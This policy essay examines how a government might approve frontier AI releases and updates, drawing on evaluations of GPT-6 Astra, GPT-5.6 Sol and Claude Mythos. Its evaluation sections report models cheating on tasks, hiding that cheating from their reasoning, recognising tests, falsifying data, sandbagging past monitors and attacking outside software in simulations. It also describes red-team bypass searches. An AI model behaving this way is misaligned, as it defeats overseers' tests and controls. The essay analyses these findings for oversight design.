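An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, called for a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model to have had one. The company defined this as either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that also counts algorithmic improvements, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work. The six-month limit was crude, but it caught gradual improvements that no single test would show.

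Anthropic has since reorganised its policy around periodic Risk Reports. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on their scope and timing, but Anthropic decides when a new model is "significantly more capable" and needs a separate analysis. According to its log of changes, the company clarified its threshold for automated research in April after readers found the wording ambiguous.

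The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers some changes that involve no training. Letting customers fine-tune a model, or publishing its weights, can require a new assessment if the old one no longer reasonably applies. This would be a good test for an approval law, provided an official could overrule the company's judgment.

### One set of weights, several levels of risk

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two models have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. At launch, vetted life scientists could apply for Mythos's looser biology safeguards, while the looser cyber safeguards were due "in the near future". Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan code for flaws, is open to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan.

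A regulator that approved only the weights would have approved all three products, as well as any later version with weaker filters. The risk depends on the weights, the safeguards, the tools and the people who have access, so an approval has to cover a particular combination of them. The Code of Practice comes close to this. It provides for one model having versions with different tools or safeguards, and generally requires the assessment to include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

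Testers also need to see more than one version. Testing Mythos 5.1 shows what the model can do, while testing Fable 5.1 shows how much of that capability an ordinary user can access. According to Anthropic, the system card states which version each test examined.

Fable 5.1 also shows how changes can interact. Anthropic says that the model has stronger cyber abilities than any it had released before, and that its safeguards now let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Either change might be harmless on its own, so reviewers would want to test the two together.

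Some safeguard changes cannot wait, however. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June with a hidden safeguard that weakened its help to people working on frontier AI development. Users were furious, and within 48 hours the company replaced it with a safeguard that visibly hands the request to an older model, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The changelog in the model's system card records the switch. If every safeguard change needed approval, users would have had the hidden safeguard for weeks longer.

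### How small updates add up

A regulator could require a new review whenever a model becomes sufficiently more capable, but it would have to choose a baseline. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into one score. Six OpenAI releases scored, in order, 154.7, 155.9, 156.2, 157.9, 158.6 and 161.3. Suppose officials reviewed the first, and the law required another review after a rise of at least 2 points.

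| Score | Rise over the previous release | Review due? | Rise over the last reviewed version | Review due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 154.7 | – | Already reviewed | – | Already reviewed |
| 155.9 | 1.2 | No | 1.2 | No |
| 156.2 | 0.3 | No | 1.5 | No |
| 157.9 | 1.7 | No | 3.2 | Yes |
| 158.6 | 0.7 | No | 0.7 | No |
| 161.3 | 2.7 | Yes | 3.4 | Yes |

If the law compares each release with the one before it, only the final release needs a review. By then, the public has been using a model 3.9 points above the one officials examined. If the law compares each release with the most recently reviewed version, the model that scored 157.9 also needs a review and then becomes the new baseline.

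The first method is also easy to game. A developer could add 1.9 points every month, nearly 23 points in a year, and never trigger a review. It might do this without meaning to avoid the rule, because it prefers to release improvements in small steps.

The 2-point threshold is only an illustration. Rather than rely on a general index, a regulator would track measures of specific risks, such as the share of realistic network attacks that a model completes, and compare each with the last reviewed version. A model can gain points on a general index by getting better at mathematics without becoming more dangerous. It can also learn a good deal about pathogens from a little specialised training while its overall score barely moves.

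### How other regulators handle change

#### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear planned changes to an AI medical device in advance, a power that Congress confirmed in 2022. The manufacturer's application includes a plan that sets out the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

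Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from a new type of scanner only if the updated program still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For many devices, FDA guidance tells manufacturers to compare the changed product with the version the agency last cleared, which prevents the drift in the Epoch example.

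A frontier developer could use such a plan to adjust a filter or connect another database, but probably not for a bigger training run.

#### Aviation

Under US aviation rules, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics that matter for safety, and major otherwise. A manufacturer can approve minor changes by a method agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

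The FAA's rule on changed products, 14 CFR 21.101, deals with old designs that manufacturers keep improving. If a change is significant, the changed parts and the areas they affect must generally meet current safety standards, although the original aircraft only had to meet older ones. A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier design changes. An AI regulator could use the same principle to apply its current tests to an updated model, including tests introduced since the first review.

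Such a system can fail when the people applying the rules do not know about a major change, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. During development, Boeing changed an automatic flight-control function so that it could move part of the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it. The function contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

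#### Nuclear power

The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets a US plant operator make some changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence amendment. The operator compares the change with the plant's safety analysis, which describes the accidents that the designers considered. It needs an amendment if the change would, among other things:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident in the analysis;
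- make a different type of accident possible;
- weaken a limit that protects the barriers around radioactive material;
- depart from the approved method of calculating safety.

The operator must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes under the rule and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

This is probably the best model for AI updates, because the need for a review depends on whether the change undermines the original safety argument, however large the change looks. Its weakness is that the operator applies the test. The San Onofre plant in California replaced its steam generators largely under this rule. Tubes in the new generators wore out much faster than expected, one leaked in January 2012, and the plant never reopened. A full licence review might have found the design fault.

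#### Vehicle software

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles in the EU and other places that apply it, but not the United States. Before approving a type of vehicle, authorities must certify that the manufacturer has a sound system for managing updates, and they must renew the certificate at least every three years. For each update, the manufacturer records whether it affects an approved system or adds functions that the vehicle lacked when it was approved. The manufacturer can normally send new map data straight to drivers, but must go back to the authority before releasing a change to braking software that affects the approval.

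The regulation also uses identification numbers to link approved systems to their software versions, so inspectors can check what a particular car is running. AI developers often change a hosted model without changing its name. A similar identifier, covering the weights, safeguards and tools together, would let officials and customers check whether they were using the approved version.

### A three-tier rule for model updates

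These regimes suggest a three-tier rule. The developer would compare each proposed version with the last one officials reviewed and place the update in the highest tier that applies.

1. Log. The update stays within limits that officials have already approved, and tests show no material increase in any specific risk. The developer records the new version and the test results, and releases it immediately.
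2. Notify. The update alters something that the approval relied on, or changes the weights, but the risks remain within the approved limits. The developer tells the authority and waits a few working days, during which officials can require a review.
3. Review again. The update creates a route to harm that the last review did not consider, breaks one of its assumptions, or pushes a measured risk past the allowed margin. The release waits for a decision.

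Suppose officials approved Larch as a hosted service that can answer questions and write code but cannot connect to other networks. They relied on tests showing that its filter blocked at least 99% of requests for help with an attack. They also approved a change plan that lets the developer adjust the filter as long as it still passes those tests.

| Update to Larch | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
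| A stricter filter, after users find a bypass | Log | It lowers the risk, and users should get it the same day |
| A filter that refuses fewer harmless requests and still blocks 99% of attacks | Log | The approved plan allows it |
| A filter that no longer covers one type of attack | Review again | The approval assumed that the filter covered it |
| A calculator | Log | It adds no route to harm |
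| Search in a fixed medical library | Notify | Larch gets new information but cannot act on other systems |
| Permission to run code on outside networks | Review again | Larch could carry out an attack itself |
| Retraining that improves its writing, with no rise in measured risks | Notify | New weights can behave in ways the tests missed |
| Retraining that pushes its attack score past the margin | Review again | Officials have not examined a model this capable |

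The safeguard examples show why it matters whether a change strengthens or weakens a safeguard. In April, Larch's developer relaxed the model's filter after complaints. That update could be harmless or serious, depending on what the filter stopped blocking. If the developer had a change plan, it could find out by running a test that officials had already accepted. Otherwise, it should notify them of even small reductions in safeguards.

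Tools are harder to sort because a tool that is harmless alone can be dangerous in combination with another. A code editor and a web browser might each go in the log, but together they could let Larch write an attack and deliver it. Comparing Larch with its last reviewed version helps here too, because the developer then has to test everything added since the review together.

Requiring a full review every time retraining changes a model's weights would overload reviewers. If developers only had to log such changes, the authority would depend on the developers' choice of tests. A compromise is to require notice and a short waiting period, and officials could check a random sample of updates in more depth. The margin of change allowed without a full review would have to be narrow for the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

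The rule needs three additions. A serious incident or newly discovered bypass should reopen the assessment even if the model is unchanged, as under the EU's Code. Approval should expire after a set time, perhaps a year, because small changes and better attack methods can undermine it without any single update reaching the third tier. In an emergency, a developer should be able to tighten a safeguard without waiting, even if the update would otherwise require notice.

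The developer would do the first sorting, as operators do at nuclear plants, and would have a commercial reason to choose the lowest tier. Officials would need access to the log and the power to move an update to a higher tier and to penalize developers that deliberately misclassify changes. They would also need to compare developers' logs. If one company reported 40 updates in a year and sent 6 of them for review, while a competitor with a similar model sent none, officials would have reason to check the competitor first.

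## What reviewers test and how long it takes

When a new model or an update triggers a review, reviewers have to find out what the model can do and whether its safeguards prevent misuse. Testers are fairly good at showing that a model has a dangerous skill but much worse at showing that it lacks one, and their results can vary several-fold depending on how they run a test. A 30-day review looks manageable for the dozen or so models a year that advance the frontier, but not for every update.

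### One review from start to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of Astra by the company and several outside groups. A government review would follow much the same steps.

#### Getting the right versions

Reviewers need both the version of the model that users will get, with its safeguards, and a helpful-only version, which does not refuse dangerous requests. If a developer submitted only the version it planned to sell, and that version refused to attack a test network, reviewers could not tell whether it was capable of the attack. If the developer submitted only the helpful-only version, they could not test the safeguards.

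One of OpenAI's biology tests shows how much refusals can distort a score. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's warning line is 80%, the score obtained by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra scored 63%, below the line, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. The two figures imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals. Excluding the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the line.

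A helpful-only version doesn't always outperform the ordinary one, though. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher result, which would be a sensible rule for any reviewer.

Testers also need to see how the model reasons and to run it properly. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version, a guide to OpenAI's coding software and written answers to a questionnaire on risk. It could also read the model's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could not see Sol's chain of thought, so it had to compare Astra with an older model.

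The submitted version may not be the one that users get, because developers often keep training until shortly before launch. Outsiders therefore test an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Apollo, for example, tested a "near-final" Astra. An authority would have to repeat a sample of its tests on the final version.

#### Dangerous capabilities

In the simpler cyber tests, a model looks for a hidden string of characters by exploiting one weakness. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed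 22 steps on average. The range has no defenders, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has got inside.

OpenAI tested Astra on real products in a laboratory. Its experts supervised the model for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours and a web browser in 29. The experts then noticed that the browser copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours. Irregular, a security company, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI rated the model Critical, but a regulator who had read only Irregular's results might well have rated it one level lower.

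Biological tests use stand-in tasks, since nobody can responsibly ask a model to make a pathogen and see whether it works. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory troubleshooting to judge whether a model could help a novice, and Astra exceeded the warning line in three. Another four test whether it could help an expert design something new, mostly by asking it to predict the results of unpublished experiments. Astra stayed below the line in all four, but how reassuring that is depends on whether the lines are set correctly. OpenAI set three of those lines partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and admits that setting them is difficult.

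Tests of autonomous action check whether a model causes harm that no user requested. AISI gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, so it could do no real damage. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Reviewers who tested only the stricter wording would have reported a rate close to zero.

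#### Safeguards

Next, testers try to defeat the safeguards. Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards and received feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's automated search found new ways to get help with developing attacks, and the company added protections against them.

Reviewers also need to count how often safeguards refuse harmless requests. SecureBio found that Astra's safeguards blocked 83% of the requests SecureBio thought they should block, up from 66% for Sol, but let through 95% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

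A per-attempt refusal rate can overstate how well a model resists attack, because attackers can try again. With the outer filters switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber prompts written to trick it. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the outer filters would stop some of them. OpenAI also runs a stricter test, which the model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

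#### The developer's own evidence

Some of the best evidence comes from inside the company, and reviewers could hardly reproduce it in a month. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and had Astra carry out the next step of each in a simulation. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Reviewers could at least read a sample of the flagged and unflagged tasks and check whether the monitor had classified them correctly.

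Reviewers should also expect developers to correct what they report. Six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added detail about the limits of its alignment tests. Later in September, it revised some health scores because it had set up the test incorrectly. An authority deciding on launch day would have had the uncorrected scores.

#### The report

A useful report gives the conditions and margin of error for each test, and lists the tests that the reviewers did not finish. It also has to reach the people who decide whether to approve the release. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's report. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Government reviewers would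 need the right to report their findings without the developer's consent.

### How much weight the results can bear

#### Cheating

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Sol's time horizon was hard to measure because Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

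| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what its tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest estimate is about a day and a half of human work, and the highest is nearly seven weeks. The range around the middle estimate extends to more than five working years. If a law barred approval above 40 hours, Sol would pass under the usual method but fail under the other two.

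METR considers none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That seems reasonable, but in an approval process it would mean relying on the applicant's evidence when the independent test had failed to produce a robust figure.

Like Sol, every model that AISI checked tried to cheat, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. Asking the models about it helps little, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often didn't mention it in their chain of thought. AISI's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a result. This slows them down, and the institute worries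 that faster releases will leave too little time to read the transcripts.

#### The test harness

A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents tasks to the model and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, is an example, though it does not measure danger. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the organisation's standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving earlier reasoning and compressing long conversations, and 96.7% with that harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

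OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After Astra's launch, many reports nonetheless compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage did too. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

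To decide whether to approve a model, reviewers should test what a determined user could get out of it, using the strongest harness such a user could plausibly build. To compare models over time, they need a fixed harness. AISI similarly varies computing effort by purpose. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures trends but allows up to 100 million on its ranges, and it expects scores to rise further with more tokens.

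#### Too few attempts

In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the April version. It also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The results on the second range make it much more likely that the improvement was real, and AISI concludes that its estimates can change with later versions of the same model. If an authority had approved the April checkpoint, its estimate of the model's abilities could have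 been too low within weeks.

AISI's shorter tasks, by contrast, are now too easy for the best models, which solve nearly all of them. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI can no longer use them to measure how much better the next model is.

Some of these errors count against the developer. A model that has memorised a published flaw can look more capable than it is, and OpenAI suspects this happened in a cyber test on which Astra scored 100%. But a successful attack on a realistic target is strong evidence of capability, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers had a poor harness or too little time. It would make sense for an authority to act on a successful attack, but to require a wide margin before relying on a failed one.

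#### Models that recognise a test

Because models may behave better in tests than in use, OpenAI searched Astra's chain of thought for signs that it recognised a test. In the rerun of employees' coding tasks, the company found such signs in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. In Apollo's more artificial scenarios, Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high level of reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the maximum.

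In one of those scenarios, Astra falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo says that low rates like Astra's are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because there were so many signs of recognition and so little time.

OpenAI tried to correct for the models recognising tests by leaving out every coding task in which either model had mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is encouraging, but the correction only removes cases in which a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra can reason much more than Sol without writing. AISI estimates that, with no written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person 31 minutes, up from problems that take under 4 minutes for Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. When OpenAI told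 Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without alerting monitors built to catch deliberate underperformance.

Detecting a test can also make a model look worse. Astra often raised the possibility that AISI's exercises were simulated, and AISI does not yet know how far this explains Astra's attacks. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly identified the exercises as simulated, the 60 runs would be weaker evidence of danger. However, models from other developers have attacked real systems after mistaking them for simulations.

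METR takes some reassurance from the fact that Sol cheated and hid its mistakes fairly openly and OpenAI noticed, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ordinary testing before release can't settle whether a model has learned this, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

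### The arithmetic of review time

Outside testers have often had only days to test a model. Apollo had three days with Astra and could see its chain of thought for two of them. AISI also reports that its time was limited, and it did not finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks. It published its full account of the simulated attacks on September 28, 25 days after the launch. US officials had a total of about six weeks with GPT-5.6 before its public release.

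Under Little's law, the average number of reviews under way equals the rate at which models arrive multiplied by the time each review takes. Twelve models set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the 306 days from August 7, 2025 to June 9, 2026. If each had been reviewed for 30 days, an average of about 1.2 reviews would have been under way at a time (12 ÷ 306 × 30).

Updates change the picture. In the table, the first row uses the Epoch count, and the others are hypothetical.

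| What gets a full review | Reviews a year | Under way at 30 days each | Under way at 60 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that set a record on the index | 14 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| A monthly update from each of five developers | 60 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| An update every two weeks from each of ten developers | 260 | 21.4 | 42.7 |

Sorting the updates first would bring the number of reviews under way at a time back down, to about 3.2 if only 15% of the 260 updates needed a full review. Some of those reviews could be short. For example, when OpenAI updated GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on its earlier evaluation and checked whether anything important for risk had changed.

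The number of models under review would also rise above the average in some weeks. If record-setting models arrived at random, three or more would be under review about 12% of the time. Real launches may well cluster more than random arrivals would, as when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later.

A single developer can keep a team fully occupied. OpenAI released new models on February 5 and March 5, 2026, 28 days apart. If it kept up that pace, a team that reviewed one model at a time and took 30 days for each would fall two days further behind with each release. The thirteenth model, released 11 months after the first, would wait 24 days for its review to start.

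#### Staff and money

Current figures for the institutes' staff and budgets are scarce. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, and it has since published on topics from persuasion to research grants, so testing new models is only part of its work. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems over about two years, which is roughly the rate in the table's first row, but many of those studies may have been much narrower than a full review.

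If a full review occupies ten specialists for 30 days, the first row would require 12 specialists on average and 30 when three reviews coincide. The second row would require about 49 on average, and the third more than 210. The specialists would need to know cybersecurity, biology or machine learning well enough that developers would also want to hire them.

Reading transcripts takes up much of that time. AISI's exercises with the two wordings produced 999 runs. One person spending half an hour on each would need about 12 working weeks to read them all. Automated monitors can flag suspicious runs, but AISI warns that its own monitor may miss some cheating.

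Running the tests is also expensive. ARC Prize's tests of Astra on a single benchmark, at six levels of reasoning effort with two harnesses, cost about $359,000 in total. OpenAI used the equivalent of an estimated 200,000 hours on an older Nvidia chip for one part of its automated search for bypasses. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is $300,000, excluding the cost of the attacking models. A public authority would need a large computing budget or free access from the developers.

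#### What a binding deadline would require

Reviewing one model in thirty days, the maximum in the US executive order, is feasible if everything is ready. Reviewers might take five days to set up, ten to run tests, ten to read transcripts and repeat doubtful results, and five to write the report. This leaves no time for the developer to fix a fault and the reviewers to check the fix.

The review period should therefore start only when the authority has both versions, working access and the developer's evidence. It should restart if the developer replaces the model with a materially different checkpoint. Otherwise a developer could use up most of the month on an early version and then submit the one it wants to sell.

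The authority would also need secure test systems before the first model arrives. In the July tests described earlier, AISI switched off the cyber filters and allowed internet access to see what an attacker could do. Its security monitoring detected data leaving one of its systems on July 28. On October 1, AISI said it still had security work to do. If a similar incident forced the authority to stop testing, every deadline would keep running.

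Finally, the law would have to cover tests that are unfinished at the deadline. De Mooy's options of a bounded delay or a limited deployment would do this, provided the law allowed only one extension, for a named test. The authority would need enough staff to run three or four reviews at a time to meet its deadlines in busy months, even though the average is little more than one at a time.

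## Who decides, by what standard and with what appeal

None of the leading proposals in Congress in December 2026 would require official approval before every frontier model release. The American AI Security Act comes closest, but it would allow a release if the NSA missed its deadline. Most of the others would have private evaluators check the developer and would let the government stop a model only in an emergency.

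### Burden of proof

The burden of proof settles cases in which the evidence is unclear, as it often is with frontier models. METR, for example, could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reliably. If a law set a limit within the range of METR's estimates, whichever side had the burden of proof would probably fail, whether that was the developer trying to prove that Sol fell below the limit or the government trying to prove that Sol exceeded it.

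Drug companies bear the burden of proof, but the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, puts it on the government. If a developer contests an emergency order, the Commerce Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. First Amendment case law also gives American legislators a reason to put the burden on officials.

A law could split the burden of proof between the developer and officials. The developer would have to supply complete test results, and a missing test would count against it. Officials would have to justify a refusal on the evidence in the file. For the worst dangers, such as help with biological weapons, Congress might still want doubtful results to count against the developer.

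### What the developer has to show

Under an added-risk standard, a developer may release a model unless it makes some serious harm materially more likely. Reviewers don't have to judge the model's benefits, and they can approve harmless models quickly. But it is hard to choose what to compare the model with. If a new model is only slightly better at breaking into hospital networks than a rival's public model, its developer can argue that it adds little risk. The rival can then argue the same about its own next version, and the danger grows with each release.

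The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not claim the exclusion on the grounds that another company's model already provides the information.

Under the bill's overall standard, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have materially contributed to it by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

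Suppose Larch would save hospitals $2 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of contributing to an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, so Larch passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $3 billion and Larch fails, but current tests are not precise enough to distinguish 1% from 3%. The developer could also get Larch to pass at 3% by forecasting benefits of $4 billion a year. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but they have clinical trials that measure both in the same patients.

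The third possibility is to require a safety case that reviewers accept. A safety case sets out the assumptions behind a release, so reviewers know what to challenge and can tell later whether an update has invalidated any of them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes that developers make one before development begins. The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it. Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case that missed a serious fire hazard. One of the aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. An official inquiry found that the work on the safety case had been careless and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

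A safety case still looks like the best basis for a permanent procedure, provided the reviewers run their own tests. Fixed limits on added risk make sense for dangers that could kill many people, because nobody can estimate the benefits and probabilities well enough to weigh them against each other.

### Outcomes other than yes and no

Many frontier models will be acceptable for some users and not for others, so an authority needs to be able to attach conditions. It might allow Larch only for hospital security teams, require the developer to monitor for attacks, or forbid the developer to publish the weights. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could work this way, since an order may cover only certain people, purposes or means of access and can depend on whether specified safeguards are in place.

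Each order would also have to state the criteria for lifting it and describe any repair that could remove the danger. Anthropic had no such statement in June. A refusal under a standing approval process should meet the same requirement.

### How deadlines and silence change behaviour

Companies planning a large merger in the US notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal. An agency that needs longer can demand more documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply them. To block the merger after that, the agency must go to court.

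The agencies make these document demands in only about 2% of cases, so they can concentrate on the mergers that worry them. When the 30 days are nearly over and the agency still has doubts, the buyer often withdraws its filing and resubmits it, because it prefers a second month of review to a document demand that could take most of a year.

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, has 45 days for a first review of a foreign investment and 45 more if it investigates. Most investors don't have to file, but they have a good reason to do so voluntarily, because a cleared deal is normally safe, while CFIUS can reopen one it never cleared, even years later. The Chinese company Kunlun bought the dating app Grindr without filing, and in 2019 CFIUS made it agree to sell.

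The FDA aims to decide most standard drug applications within ten months and most priority ones within six, usually counted from 60 days after submission for new drugs. If it is late, the company has to keep waiting, because a missed deadline never counts as approval. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund the reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. Reviews became much faster.

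But the deadlines may also have affected the decisions. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, reported with colleagues in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that those drugs later had more safety problems than others. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, reviewers rush to meet a deadline even when missing it would not let the product go on sale.

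If an AI authority misses its deadline for a decision, the consequence should probably depend on the model. If early tests show no dangerous capability, allowing release by default after 30 days would keep the queue short. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, a missed deadline could trigger a single extension and send the case to a named senior official, who would have to decide and give reasons. If a missed deadline instead blocked release indefinitely, officials could refuse a model without explaining why.

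Developers also need something in return for filing early, as foreign investors get. An authority could promise not to restrict a model later over facts the developer disclosed before clearance. Anthropic lacked that protection in June. The promise would have to exclude newly discovered bypasses.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers want to protect their weights, training methods and safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would let them redact public reports if they described and justified each redaction and gave Commerce the full version. Auditors might have to read documents on the company's premises without taking notes. For security reasons, a developer could also delay publishing its report on a confidential release, as long as Commerce got the report by the day of that release. Larch's developer could then give the model to hospital security teams before attackers knew what it could do.

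Classified evidence is a harder problem, because a developer cannot answer evidence it has not seen. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms, was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The FRONTIER Act goes further, requiring Commerce at a hearing to give the developer all the information it relied on. The hearing clause makes no exception for classified material, so officials might leave out their best evidence and lose. Giving the classified evidence to lawyers with security clearances would partly solve this.

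### Appeals

An appeal is of little use if the restriction ends before the appeal is decided. Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law, and on March 3 Commerce serves a provisional order suspending Larch.

1. The order takes effect the same day. Commerce must already have given the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless it decided in writing that the danger was too close.
2. The developer has until March 13 to ask for a hearing.
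3. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 12.
4. The provisional order lapses on April 17 at the latest, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one.
5. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer can generally challenge the order in court only once it is final, though it can argue earlier that the law itself is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington can overturn an order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order stays in force while the case is pending unless the court suspends it.

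An order as short as the one against Anthropic could therefore end before any judge examined the evidence. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, holds the only earlier hearing, so the department that issued the order would also hear the complaint.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to go to a judge before taking a model off the market. Officials could not act on untested evidence, but they would lose time in an emergency. Courts can issue temporary orders within hours, so the delay might be small if the department had its evidence ready.

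Mark and Scher think developers would have little chance of defeating an approval law on due-process grounds. They still advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. The definition matters because officials generally have to provide more procedural protection when they revoke a permission than when they refuse to grant one.

The FRONTIER Act gives the hearing only to the developer. A customer such as Legion, which sued over the June order, could not ask for one. The bill also gives people who fear a model no way to challenge the Secretary's decision not to act against it.

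### Five designs

#### Approval by a specialised agency

Mark and Scher take the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as models. The FAA approves an aircraft's design separately from its production. Drug developers deal with the FDA throughout development, and nuclear developers need permission to build a plant before they need permission to operate it. An AI agency could similarly control training, the publication of weights and access to a hosted model.

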